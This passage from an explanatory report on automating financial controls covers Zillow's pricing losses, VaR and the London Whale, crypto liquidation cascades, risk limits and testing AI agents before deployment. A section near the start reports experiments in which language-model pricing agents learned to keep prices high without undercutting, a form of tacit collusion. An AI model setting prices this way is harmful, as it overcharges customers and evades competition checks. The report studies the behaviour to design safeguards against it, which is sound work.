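Overpaying appears from the accounts to have been the main cause of the loss, since the $304 million write-down made up about 72% of the home-buying division's $422 million pre-tax loss. The company blamed limited capacity for a different problem, which was that the division's revenue was $1.2 billion instead of the expected $1.45 billion. Delays may still have made the pricing errors worse, because the longer a home waits for repairs, the further ahead the model has to forecast. Even without the write-down, the division would have lost about $118 million, so better forecasts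 alone might not have saved it.

The selection effect could also have contributed, because owners know about leaks and noisy neighbours that a model may miss, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Zillow's results don't show how much this mattered. To find out, the company could have compared the later sale prices of homes whose owners accepted its offers with those of similar homes whose owners refused.

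Zillow's errors largely had a common cause, unlike the independent errors in the dealer example. One wrong forecast of the housing market affected thousands of purchases, so buying more homes increased the loss instead of averaging out the errors. Managers also decided how fast to expand, so the pricing model didn't cause the whole loss.

### Whether pricing algorithms collude

Prices that are too profitable are harder to notice than prices that lose money. Competition normally keeps prices close to costs because each seller can win customers by undercutting the others. If the sellers' software learns not to undercut, prices can stay high even if nobody has agreed to fix them.

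Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 price competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest cooperating. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

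Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One stressed profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit prompt led to much higher prices, with total profits close to those of a monopoly. The researchers then returned to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, which made it set higher prices. In an August 2026 revision, they report that the results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

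The information agents can see also affects the prices they set. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every sale. Agents that set a new price each round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Prices fell close to cost when agents saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. In separate tests, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

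In one run, a language model and a very simple program both reached the maximum price in round 21 and stayed there. The program raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. From the third round, the language model matched the program's price exactly. The two then split the sales, so the program kept raising its price.

Language models don't always keep prices high. Against four standard learning algorithms, the agents with summarised histories earned 71–72% of the total profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting. An algorithm that made full use of the rival's prices did the same to a language model, taking 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also argues that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent gives less weight to future profits than the other does.

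There is also some evidence from real markets. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), profit margins at German petrol stations with one local competitor rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Most of the research covers markets with two sellers, and collusion is harder to sustain when there are more.

Securities dealers differ from petrol stations and simulated shops, but some of the same conditions exist in finance. Fish and colleagues cite a simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) in which trading algorithms learned to sustain profits above the competitive level. The risk is probably greatest for assets such as rarely traded bonds, where two or three dealers may see each other's quotes, and smallest for shares in large companies, where many dealers compete.

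Hiding rivals' quotes from the model may reduce the risk, but those quotes also help to reveal a stale price. A firm can give rivals' quotes to a separate program that can block the model's quotes but not change them. The firm should also compare its spreads with its costs, because a check for losses alone won't flag high profits. Bichler and colleagues note that reviewing the prompt and the language model isn't enough, because the same model behaved differently when given different information.

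### What each check catches and misses

The traditional safeguard is **independent price verification**, in which product controllers compare the firm's prices with outside prices. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, expects banks to have this check (*Accounting issues*, 2026). The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Independent Price Verification* (2015) requires it at least monthly, or more often for some markets. A model that updates one quote every second produces about 2.6 million quotes in a month. A monthly check can correct the value of a bond that the firm still holds, but it can't prevent bad trades between checks. Price verification is also weak for assets with few outside prices, where two data companies may be repeating the same dealer's quote.

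**Data-age tests** check how old the market data is before each quote. For an active share, the software might block a quote if the latest price it has received is more than two seconds old. The test doesn't check whether a recent price is correct, and it won't catch a feed that keeps sending an old price with a new time stamp. Comparing related assets can help catch such a feed, because if the whole market has fallen by 2% and the price of one large share hasn't moved, that share's feed may have failed. A two-second limit would block nearly every quote for a bond that trades twice a week, so that bond needs a different test or a human trader.

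A **challenger model** is a second, simpler model that prices the same asset. Like any second checker, it needs its own source of data. For options, it could be the SVI formula, which was less accurate than Rodriguez Manzi's networks but produced contradictory prices far less often. The firm can also recheck a sample of the network's prices with the original simulation. At 48 seconds per set, van den Berg's simulation could reprice 750 sets in a ten-hour night. This would show whether the network reproduces the simulation's prices, but not whether the simulation describes the market.

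**Tolerance bands** set how far the model's price may differ from an independent price before the software blocks the quote. They catch large mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, but not the selection effect. In the dealer example, blocking every estimate more than 0.50 from fair value would stop about 1% of quotes and still leave 93% of the loss to informed clients, because most of it comes from small errors. A much narrower band works only if the independent price is very accurate. The firm also shouldn't centre the band on the model's own previous price, because the band would then never catch slow drift and would block quotes immediately in a genuine crash.

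The firm has to look at its trades to detect the selection effect. Software can compare each trade with an independent market price one minute later and record how much the dealer gained or lost. In the example, the average result would be a loss of 0.13. If the market typically moves by 0.50 in a minute, about 64 trades are enough to put that average two standard errors below zero, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A busy desk could make that many trades in minutes. The firm should also calculate the result for each client and type of asset, because profits from uninformed clients can hide losses to informed ones.

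**Profit-and-loss attribution** divides the day's result into market moves, new trades and an unexplained remainder. Suppose a desk's options should gain $50,000 when a share rises by $1, but gain only $20,000. Someone has to explain the missing $30,000, which may come from a bad hedge or a wrong price. The Basel Committee expects banks to do this at least as often as their risk-management horizon, so for many trading desks it happens daily, after the quotes have gone out. It can miss an error that never changes. If the model values a bond at $102 every day when it is worth $98, the daily profit is zero and there's nothing to explain until the firm sells.

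The software also needs a rule for **widening or stopping quotes** when the right price becomes uncertain. For instance, it could quote normally while the model and the challenger differ by less than 0.10, add the difference to each side of the quote when they are further apart, and stop at 0.50. Some models also estimate their own uncertainty. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* lists this as an advantage of Gaussian processes, an alternative to neural networks that suits problems with up to about 15 inputs. Comparing the model with the challenger does not reveal errors that they share, and an uncertainty estimate can be too low in conditions absent from the model's training data.

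Stopping also creates problems. If many dealers use similar rules, they may all stop at once, leaving clients with nobody to trade with. The firm also still holds whatever it bought before it stopped. If the model calculates the hedges too, the firm needs another way to calculate them and a trader on call who can place them at night.

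## Running risk limits, margin calls and liquidations automatically

A wrong measure of risk can affect everything a firm holds, whereas a wrong price loses a dealer money only on the trades it affects. This is because software compares the risk measure with the firm's limits and then blocks orders, demands collateral or sells assets. A risk officer overseeing the process can question an odd figure before anyone acts on it, but if the process runs unattended, the software may start selling assets before anyone has checked the figure.

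### From a risk figure to a forced sale

The most common risk measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. A portfolio with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. VaR doesn't show whether the loss on those days will be $11 million or $100 million.

For a single holding whose returns follow a bell curve, the calculation is short:

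99% VaR = value of the holding × daily volatility × 2.33

The multiplier is 2.33 because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Shares worth $200 million with a daily volatility of 2% therefore have a VaR of about $9.3 million. Banks with thousands of positions often apply past market moves to their current holdings instead, but volatility affects the result in much the same way.

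If the desk that holds these shares has a VaR limit of $12 million, software can recalculate VaR after each trade and block any order that would breach the limit. But if the volatility estimate rises to 4%, VaR doubles to $18.6 million and the desk is over its limit without having traded. To get back under, it has to sell $71 million of shares in a volatile market, reducing the holding to $129 million.

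A clearing house makes margin calls to collect variation margin, which covers losses that have already happened, and initial margin, which covers losses that might happen before it could close the position. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of futures and initial margin is 6%. If the price falls by 3%, the bank owes $3 million in variation margin. If the fall also leads the clearing house's model to raise the rate to 9%, initial margin rises from $6 million to $8.7 million, and the bank owes $5.7 million in total.

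Clearing houses can make margin calls during the day, and often expect payment within an hour or so. A member generally has to pay before disputing the amount, because missing the deadline can count as a default. A bank that calculates its collateral needs only overnight will learn of the call shortly before payment is due. Software can forecast the call from live prices, but the bank also needs cash in an account it can use at that hour.

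A clearing house can reduce the jump by collecting more margin in calm periods, and European Union rules include a 25% buffer as one option. In the example, the bank would have paid 7.5% from the start. If the clearing house then released the whole buffer, the call would be about $4.2 million instead of $5.7 million.

### Figures that are too slow or too jumpy

A "real-time" VaR usually uses current positions and prices, but its volatility estimate still comes from past days. The number of days determines how quickly the estimate reacts. The table compares estimates from the last 20 and the last 250 trading days for the same $200 million of shares in two cases. In the first, daily volatility doubles from 2% to 4%. In the second, the market is calm, but a faulty feed records a 20% fall that never happened.

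| Situation | Correct VaR | VaR from 20 days | VaR from 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days after volatility doubles | $18.6m | $14.7m | $9.8m |
| One false 20% fall in the data | $9.3m | $22.7m | $11.0m |

With a $12 million limit, the 250-day version lets the desk keep its whole position in a dangerous market, even if the software recalculates VaR every second. The 20-day version reacts to the danger, but one bad price would also trigger the sale of $94 million of shares, and deleting that price afterwards would correct the VaR without reversing the sale.

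No choice of window solves both problems, so a firm can make the response depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If either figure exceeds the limit, the software blocks new risk and calls someone, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It sells only if both figures exceed the limit and a separate price source confirms the market move. In both rows of the table, this rule would block new risk without selling anything, and the separate price source would help the person on call tell a real crisis from a faulty feed.

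Banks test VaR by counting exceptions, the days on which they lost more than the VaR estimate. Exceptions at large US banks reached their highest level since 2021 in the quarter of President Trump's April 2025 tariff announcement, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. Goldman Sachs had two, of $153 million and $142 million. A correct model would produce two or more in about 13% of quarters by chance, so Goldman's results alone are weak evidence that its model was wrong. The rise across several banks is better evidence that a sudden market change made their VaR estimates too low at the same time. The banks still had record trading revenue that quarter, so a VaR model can be wrong on the worst days even when the business does well overall.

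### The London Whale

In the best-known case of a risk figure that was too low, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. Bruno Iksil, the trader responsible for the positions, was called the London Whale by other traders because the positions were so large.

In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row. When it switched to a new VaR model on 30 January, its reported VaR immediately fell by about half, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019). The office now appeared to be within its limit, although the change had not reduced its positions.

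*The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the report of JPMorgan's internal task force on how the model worked. A mathematician in London had built it as a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. The bank's Model Review Group noticed this and another significant flaw but approved the model anyway, saying that the office should automate the process and fix the flaw. After the losses, the group found several more errors and discovered that nobody had automated the process.

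One of those errors was in a formula for the change in a rate. The modeller had meant to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the spreadsheet "divided by their sum instead." If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct change is 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would divide 10 by 210 and give 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the formula halved every change, and the task force thought it had probably halved the volatility estimate too.

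The flaw that the reviewers had already noticed also made the portfolio look safer. The model gave some rarely traded contracts the same price each day instead of estimating it from similar contracts that traded more often. Because an unchanging price has no volatility, those contracts looked less risky than they were. The new method may also have lowered VaR for legitimate reasons, so these errors may not account for the whole drop.

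In May 2012, the bank went back to the old model and raised the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By then, the net face value of the portfolio's contracts had grown from about $51 billion to $157 billion. The office also breached its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year but kept trading. Software that enforced the limits other than VaR might well have stopped the growth, but enforcing the VaR limit alone would have let the portfolio keep growing for as long as the understated figure stayed below that limit.

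Kwak argues that errors that understate risk are the ones that go uncorrected. If the formula had doubled volatility, the office would have had to make smaller bets, and its analysts would have searched the model for the cause. He has no data on how common such errors are, but the incentive he describes is real, and automation can strengthen it, since an overstated risk figure stops orders and annoys traders while an understated one triggers no alert.

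A firm can correct for this by treating an unexplained fall in VaR like a breach of the limit. If VaR drops by half overnight, the software should keep using the previous figure until someone has identified which positions became safer. Counting the days when losses exceed VaR also helps, but more slowly. If VaR is half what it should be and returns follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about 12% of days instead of 1%. A month of 21 trading days still has a 6% chance of including no such day, and the count is useless if the desk's reported losses are also wrong.

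### How forced sales feed on themselves

Even when the figures are correct, a risk limit can make a loss worse by forcing a fund to sell after prices fall. A fund with assets of 1,000 and debt of 800 has equity of 200, so its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 5. Suppose 5 is also its cap. If prices fall by 5%, assets drop to 950 and equity to 150. The cap then allows only 750 in assets, so the fund has to sell 200 and use the money to repay debt.

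If the sale itself lowers the price, the fund loses money on what it still holds and has to sell again. The table compares a deep market, where each 100 sold lowers the price by 1%, with a thin market, where each 20 sold lowers it by the same amount.

| Step | Sale, deep market | Equity after | Sale, thin market | Equity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial 5% fall | none | 150 | none | 150 |
| Round 1 | 200 | 135 | 200 | 75 |
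| Round 2 | 60 | 131 | 300 | 19 |
| Round 3 | 16 | 130 | 225 | 8 |

In the deep market, the loop dies out with equity near 130. In the thin market, the initial fall and three rounds of sales reduce equity from 200 to about 8, although every sale complied with the rule.

The difference comes from how much each sale adds to the next. When the fund loses 1, its equity falls by 1 and its permitted assets fall by 5. Its actual assets have fallen by only 1, so it has to sell another 4. In general:

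next sale ÷ previous sale = (leverage cap − 1) × assets still held × fractional price fall per unit sold

After the first sale the fund holds 750. In the deep market, the ratio of the next sale to the last is 4 × 750 × 0.0001 = 0.3, so each sale is less than a third of the one before. In the thin market it is 4 × 750 × 0.0005 = 1.5, so the second sale is larger than the first. The ratio falls later only because the fund has little left to sell.

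These figures assume that the fund makes each sale at the price just before that sale pushes it down, which makes the result too mild. They also assume that no bargain hunters appear, which makes the result too harsh.

Selling more slowly helps if the fund's own sales are pushing prices down, because it gives buyers time to return. But it can be ruinous if prices are falling for another reason, as with the earlier client whose shares kept falling while a risk officer considered a sale. If news lowered prices by another 5% every hour, the fund would lose all its equity within four hours, even if it sold 50 an hour with no lasting effect on the price. A system that controls the speed of liquidation therefore needs some evidence of why prices are falling, which is hard to get in the first few minutes.

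Extra equity works in either case. If the fund had started with debt of 750, its leverage would have been 4, rising to 4.75 after the 5% fall. That is still below the cap, so the fund wouldn't have had to sell anything. A firm can also calculate the ratio continuously from current buy orders, and require a person's approval for further sales once the ratio passes, say, 0.5. This estimate will often be too optimistic, since buyers can withdraw their orders within seconds.

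### The night of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges are the closest natural experiment in unattended, round-the-clock risk control, because their software liquidates customers' positions without human approval. Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and have no expiry date. A customer with $1,000 of collateral might hold a $10,000 position, so a fall of roughly 10% would use up all the collateral (*Autodeleveraging*, 2025). The exchange has to liquidate the position before then, or it may owe the winning side more than it can collect from the loser.

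On Friday 10 October 2025, the US government announced large new tariffs on Chinese imports. Cryptocurrency exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the most ever in a single day, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Bitcoin fell 18% from its all-time high, and smaller coins fell further. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the liquidations to 20:50 UTC. That was 4:50 p.m. in New York, after the stock market had closed for the weekend, and 4:50 a.m. on Saturday in Singapore.

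The $19 billion is the size of the positions, not the money that customers lost. If the positions had averaged ten times leverage, the collateral behind them would have been about $1.9 billion. The total is also uncertain because Binance, the largest exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) therefore had to infer minute-by-minute selling from other data. The trading log used in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* lists each liquidation twice, once for each side of the trade, so counting every entry would double the total.

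Some customers lost positions because of how an exchange priced their collateral. USDe, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while it traded close to a dollar on other markets. Binance valued the token using prices from its own market, so a customer who had posted 100,000 USDe and needed $80,000 of collateral would have appeared to have only $65,000. The software would have liquidated the position even though it was sound at prices elsewhere. Binance later paid about $283 million to customers affected by the fall in USDe and two other tokens, and changed how it values them.

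Researchers and exchanges still disagree about what caused the crash. *Where does the criticality live?* calls it a "collateral-depeg cascade", which makes the failing tokens central. Binance said the wider market reached its low before those tokens fell furthest, so they could not have started the crash. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* classes the crash as an outside shock. Both accounts could be right if the tariff news started the fall and the tokens' falling prices then added to the liquidations.

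The outside-shock label comes from a statistical test, not from evidence about who sold and why. Before some collapses, a market recovers more slowly from each small disturbance, so successive price changes become more alike. Researchers looked for this pattern, called critical slowing down, in seven crypto cascades between 2022 and 2025. They found it in five and labelled the other two, in February and October 2025, as outside shocks. The April 2025 crash also followed a tariff announcement but did show the pattern, so the label doesn't fully match the news. The warning sign was missing before the largest of the seven cascades, which is more useful to know when running a risk system than how each cascade was labelled.

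The subtitle of *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* describes the event's branching as "subcritical", meaning that each liquidation sets off less than one more on average. This corresponds to a ratio below 1 in the fund example. Such a cascade can still do a lot of damage. At a ratio of 0.9, an initial sale of 100 leads to total sales of 1,000 before the loop dies out (100 ÷ (1 − 0.9)).

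### When the software closes winning positions

Liquidation fails if nobody will buy at a price that leaves the exchange solvent. The exchange's insurance fund covers the first losses. If the fund runs out, exchanges use automatic deleveraging, in which software closes the positions of customers on the winning side of the market against the losers'. Several large exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, did this on 10 October, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). The affected customers had met every margin requirement.

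Most exchanges choose whose positions to close by ranking customers on percentage profit multiplied by leverage, then close positions one at a time from the top. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing the most leveraged positions first until their leverage matches the next customer's, then reducing both together. In the table below, three customers have each bet $1,000 on a falling price and have the same percentage profit. The exchange needs to close $1,000 in total.

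| Customer | Equity | Position before | After the queue | After equalising leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 (10×) | $0 | $333 (3.3×) |
| B | $200 | $1,000 (5×) | $1,000 (5×) | $667 (3.3×) |
| C | $500 | $1,000 (2×) | $1,000 (2×) | $1,000 (2×) |

If the price then rebounds by 25%, B loses $250 under the queue, $50 more than B has, and the exchange has a new shortfall. If the exchange equalises leverage instead, all three customers can cover their losses. Campbell and colleagues prove that, for a single asset, this method minimises the exchange's expected future shortfall, whatever the distribution of later price moves. Customers also gain nothing by splitting their holdings across several accounts.

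When Campbell and colleagues applied a multi-asset version of their method to Hyperliquid's data from 10 October, it produced a lower expected shortfall than the exchange's actual choices. Hyperliquid had tended to close affected accounts completely, with little regard for their leverage. The comparison measures risk to the exchange but not fairness to customers. Campbell and colleagues concede that customers who have just made large profits may pose little risk.

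When an exchange closes a winning position, it can hurt a careful customer most. A trader who owns $1 million of Bitcoin and has bet $1 million on a fall is protected in both directions. If the exchange closes the bet and Bitcoin drops another 5%, the trader loses $50,000 that the hedge would have covered. An analysis by Jia and colleagues, which Campbell and colleagues cite, found that many of Hyperliquid's closures were profitable for customers in hindsight because they happened near the market's low. But the effect varied, because the closures came in several waves and a customer's place in the queue mattered.

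### What carries over to banks and clearing houses

Crypto exchanges have to act at once partly because they can't easily pursue a debtor later. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* points out that where customers hold their own assets, delayed, discretionary recovery is often impossible, so a rule has to restore solvency during the event. A bank knows its clients and can sue them for a shortfall. A clearing house deals mostly with banks and brokers, holds a default fund that they have paid into, and can usually ask the remaining members for more if one fails. It can also auction the failed member's positions over several days. Most banks' clients also have much lower leverage than crypto traders, so a 10% fall rarely uses up all their collateral.

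These differences give people more time to decide, but their decisions can also go badly. When nickel prices soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades already made. Campbell and colleagues call the intervention opaque and note the lawsuits and lasting damage to confidence that followed. A published rule at least lets customers know in advance what may happen to them.

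A clearing house that exhausts its resources may also make winning members pay for someone else's default. It does this by withholding part of the gains it owes them, but unlike automatic deleveraging, it leaves their positions open.

A bank that values a client's bond collateral from a single price source can liquidate a financially sound client if that source fails at night. Software should therefore make forced sales only when two independent prices agree. The bank should also agree with clients in advance on how it will compensate them for a mistaken liquidation, since a client who loses a position overnight may miss a price recovery the next morning.

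### When many firms use similar models

Like the payment caps described earlier, a risk limit that works for each part of a system may fail for the whole. Suppose a bank has five trading desks, each at its VaR limit of $10 million. If their results are unrelated, the bank's total VaR is about $22 million ($10 million × √5). If AI agents on all five desks respond to the same signal and buy the same bonds, the total is $50 million, even though no desk has breached its limit.

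de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, prove the general point with an example from lending. Each agent in it treats equal scores equally and so passes its own check, but together the agents approve fewer applicants from a group with shorter credit records and no worse ability to repay. The researchers, who work at the Spanish bank Santander, suggest also monitoring the combined behaviour of all agents and comparing it with what the bank expected. They have tested the idea only in simulations, one of which they designed to show the benefit. For market risk the remedy is familiar, because banks already add up positions across desks. An unattended system has to do so before it releases an order, or five agents can each use the same remaining capacity at once.

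No bank can add up positions across its competitors. The fund in the deep market survived because it was the only one selling. If five identical funds have the same leverage cap, each sells 200 after the initial fall, and the price drops by 10% instead of 2%. Each fund then takes the same losses as the one in the thin market and ends up with about 8. If the other four had leverage of only 3, they wouldn't have to sell and might buy.

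Firms that share an AI model could make the same errors at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that the financial system can't diversify away the risk of a fault in a shared model by adding more firms. Suppose each of 100 firms has a wrong risk figure on 1% of nights, so that on average one firm is wrong each night. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more firms are wrong on the same night is less than one in a million. If half of each firm's errors come from a model they all share, all 100 are wrong together about once every 200 nights.

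Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve employees writing in their own names, also show that firms can become correlated without a shared fault if they copy each other more in a crisis. They conclude that monitoring can't remove the common risk and that regulators need to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. Their result assumes that no review can intercept an irreversible action, which fits an instant payment better than a large liquidation that a firm can break into stages. Their numbers are illustrative, so the study shows how the risk could arise but not how large it is.

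Regulators have raised the same concern more cautiously. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, listed closer correlation between markets among the main risks from AI, alongside dependence on a few suppliers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models could take similar positions and amplify a shock by reacting in the same way. Both bodies were describing what could happen as firms use more AI.

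Banks' models may behave less uniformly because banks give them different data, instructions and limits. In the pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues, the same language model behaved differently when it received different information. Models may also herd less than people. In 2025 Lee and Anne Lundgaard Hansen, another Federal Reserve economist, repeated classic experiments on herding in financial markets with language models in place of human traders. The models relied more on their own information and copied other traders less than people had. But they could be led to herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit, a likely instruction for a trading system.

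A model that recommends holding doesn't help much if a hard limit or a margin call forces a sale. In the five-fund example, the funds sell together because they have the same caps and leverage, even though nobody panics and no model is wrong. This could happen with five different AI models or with none. Differences in leverage, limits and the time allowed to correct a breach therefore probably matter at least as much as differences between models. A firm can't see how close its competitors are to their limits, but it can test its own liquidation rules by assuming that four similar firms are selling at the same time.

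## Testing before people step back, and after every change

Limits on payments, prices and forced sales protect a firm only if someone has tested them under realistic conditions before the staff leave. A firm can test them in five stages, each closer to real work than the last.

| Stage | What the software does | Move on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Processes old cases with known answers | It makes no more errors than clerks on the same cases | It repeats a mistake that once cost the firm money |
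| Broken inputs | Processes damaged or misleading cases | It stops, asks for help or takes the agreed fallback | It completes a wrong payment, quote or entry |
| Shadow running | Processes live items while staff do the real work | It has handled enough clean items, including a month-end | It makes one error too large for the firm to bear |
| Small limits | Acts alone on low-risk items under tight caps | A month passes with no unexplained difference, and staff can stop it in time | It attempts a forbidden action |
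| Wider authority | Takes on one new type of item, or a higher cap, at a time | The new items pass the same tests | Any of the failures above occurs |

Before testing starts, the firm should write down the minimum results the system must achieve, because people who want to launch will find reasons to excuse a failure. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, call these minimums "floors". Missing one blocks approval even if average performance is high. MLCommons (2025), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has proposed a similar prototype "maturity ladder", which an AI product climbs by meeting reliability thresholds.

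**Replay** needs a large set of old cases. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, suggests using several years of real trading requests with the expected output for each. In one of Shen's hypothetical cases, a client asks for 234,000 Tesla shares and an AI agent reads this as $234,000 worth. At about $330 a share, the client would get only 709 shares. A replay would catch the mistake because the correct order is on file.

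In a test on past cases, the software should have access only to what was available at the time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes letting an agent query live systems again, where the data may have changed, from giving it frozen answers. Frozen answers need a rule for lookups that nobody made before. A language model's training data may also cover later events, which would make its trading and risk decisions look better than they are. If the software disagrees with the decision on file, someone other than the person who made that decision should settle the disagreement.

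Test scores also have to count the cases that the software never finishes. In banking tests in Khatchadourian (2026), *DFAH-Bench*, 98% of the answers that an AI checker returned contained a valid verdict, but it gave valid verdicts on only 70% of the actions it was meant to check. Nearly all the other actions exceeded a limit on input size. Large cases are often complicated, so leaving them out can make the score misleadingly high.

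To test broken inputs, testers might delete a country code, freeze a price feed, send a file twice or cut the connection halfway through a payment. They should decide beforehand which results ought to change. A new price should change a quote, for example, but a new date format shouldn't.

Shadow running exposes the software to unusual cases that nobody thought to test. Staff shouldn't see the software's answers before they finish their own work, or they may copy them. Someone should investigate every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, since the clerk and the software can make the same mistake. But shadow running can't show how other people will react to the software's output. Informed clients can't trade on a quote the software never sends, so a pricing model can look profitable in shadow running and lose money once it is live.

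**Small limits** might allow payments of up to $1,000 each and $20,000 a night, only to long-standing suppliers. Success with these payments is little evidence that the system can handle a $500,000 payment under an unusual contract, so wider authority needs fresh evidence.

### How many clean cases a firm needs

Suppose a process makes random errors at a rate of p per case. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. If np is 3, that chance is about 5%. After n clean cases, a firm can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below this limit:

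95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

The evidence needed grows quickly as the target gets stricter, and a process with few items may never produce enough of it.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Nights at 50,000 items | Nights at 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | less than 1 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | less than 1 | 150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 60 | 15,000 |

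Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases if no errors turn up, about 474,000 if one does, and about 630,000 if two do. Fixing the cause of an error changes the process, so the safest course is to start counting again after a fix.

Even good software can fail this test. A process with a true error rate of 1 in 200,000 has only a 22% chance of processing 300,000 cases without an error. A firm that wants to pass on the first attempt therefore needs software with an error rate well below its target, or a longer trial that allows a few errors.

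The firm also has to know that the cases were clean. If its checkers miss 20% of errors, it needs 375,000 apparently clean cases instead of 300,000. Checking even 300,000 by hand, at one minute each, takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Ordinary software can do most of this checking if there is an outside record to compare against, such as a bank statement. Without such a record, the firm will usually have to accept weaker evidence and keep its limits low.

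### When clean cases prove little

The formula assumes every case is independent, but many cases resemble one another. Suppose the 300,000 clean payments went to 3,000 suppliers, 100 to each. If the software reads either all of a supplier's invoices correctly or none of them, the firm has in effect tested only 3,000 cases, so it can rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 100,000.

A common-cause fault widens the gap. A trial of 250 nights with 50,000 items a night gives 12.5 million cases. If all are clean, the formula puts the error rate below about 1 in 4 million. But a bad software update or a swapped account field spoils a whole night at once, so for this kind of fault the firm has only 250 cases, and the formula puts the rate of bad nights below only about 1 in 83. Ruling out a rate of one bad night in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean nights, or 12 years at 250 nights a year.

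Rare market days are even harder to test for, because a trial in a calm year may not include any. A firm can replay past crises, but there are few of them. Even if the software handled ten crises without failing, it might still fail in one crisis out of four.

A **stress test** examines what the software would do if a particular event happened, regardless of how often such events occur. Testers could combine a price fall like the one on 10 October 2025 with a frozen feed, twice the usual volume and a duty manager who doesn't answer the phone. The software passes if the firm can bear the resulting loss.

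A **reverse stress test** starts with a loss the firm couldn't bear and looks for what could cause it. Suppose a firm can't afford to lose $2 million in one night. It suspends any account that pays out $100,000 in an hour, so one account can't cause that loss. But if the same agent pays from 25 accounts, a corrupted payee file could lead it to send out $2.5 million before all the accounts are suspended. The firm therefore needs one cap on total payments across all its accounts.

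Both tests can miss events nobody imagined, because people choose the scenarios. The reverse test reduces this problem because people don't have to start from a cause they already fear. Neither test measures how likely a disaster is. That matters less if a hard limit keeps the loss bearable whatever the cause, so long as the limit works.

### The same input, a different answer

An AI agent can pass a replay once and fail the same replay the next time, because its output varies from run to run. Suppliers can reduce this variation by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, but some often remains. One cause is that servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes tiny rounding errors in the calculation. These errors can change which word the model picks, and that can change the words that follow.

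Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested how consistently models answer questions about banks' annual reports, write client summaries and produce database queries. They ran each task 16 times at temperature zero and counted how often the text was identical. Two small models produced identical text every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work better, but they tested only one model the size of GPT-OSS-120B, and two differently worded answers can both be right. They also work at IBM, which makes one of the two small models. Even matching in all 16 runs is weak evidence of consistency, since the true rate could still be as low as about 81%.

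Later tests compared decisions and the steps behind them. In both of Khatchadourian's 2026 papers, agents handled invented compliance alerts and data errors, and the models below ran each case three times.

| Source and model | What had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khatchadourian, *Replayable Financial Agents*: Claude Sonnet 4 on data errors | Decision, in all three runs | 84% of cases |
| Same model and cases | Order of tools used, in all three runs | 26% of cases |
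| Khatchadourian, *DFAH-Bench*: GPT-5.6 Terra | Most common decision | 95% of runs |
| Same model and cases | Most common path, including inputs to each tool | 52% of runs |
| *DFAH-Bench*: Claude Sonnet 5 | Most common decision | 94% of runs |
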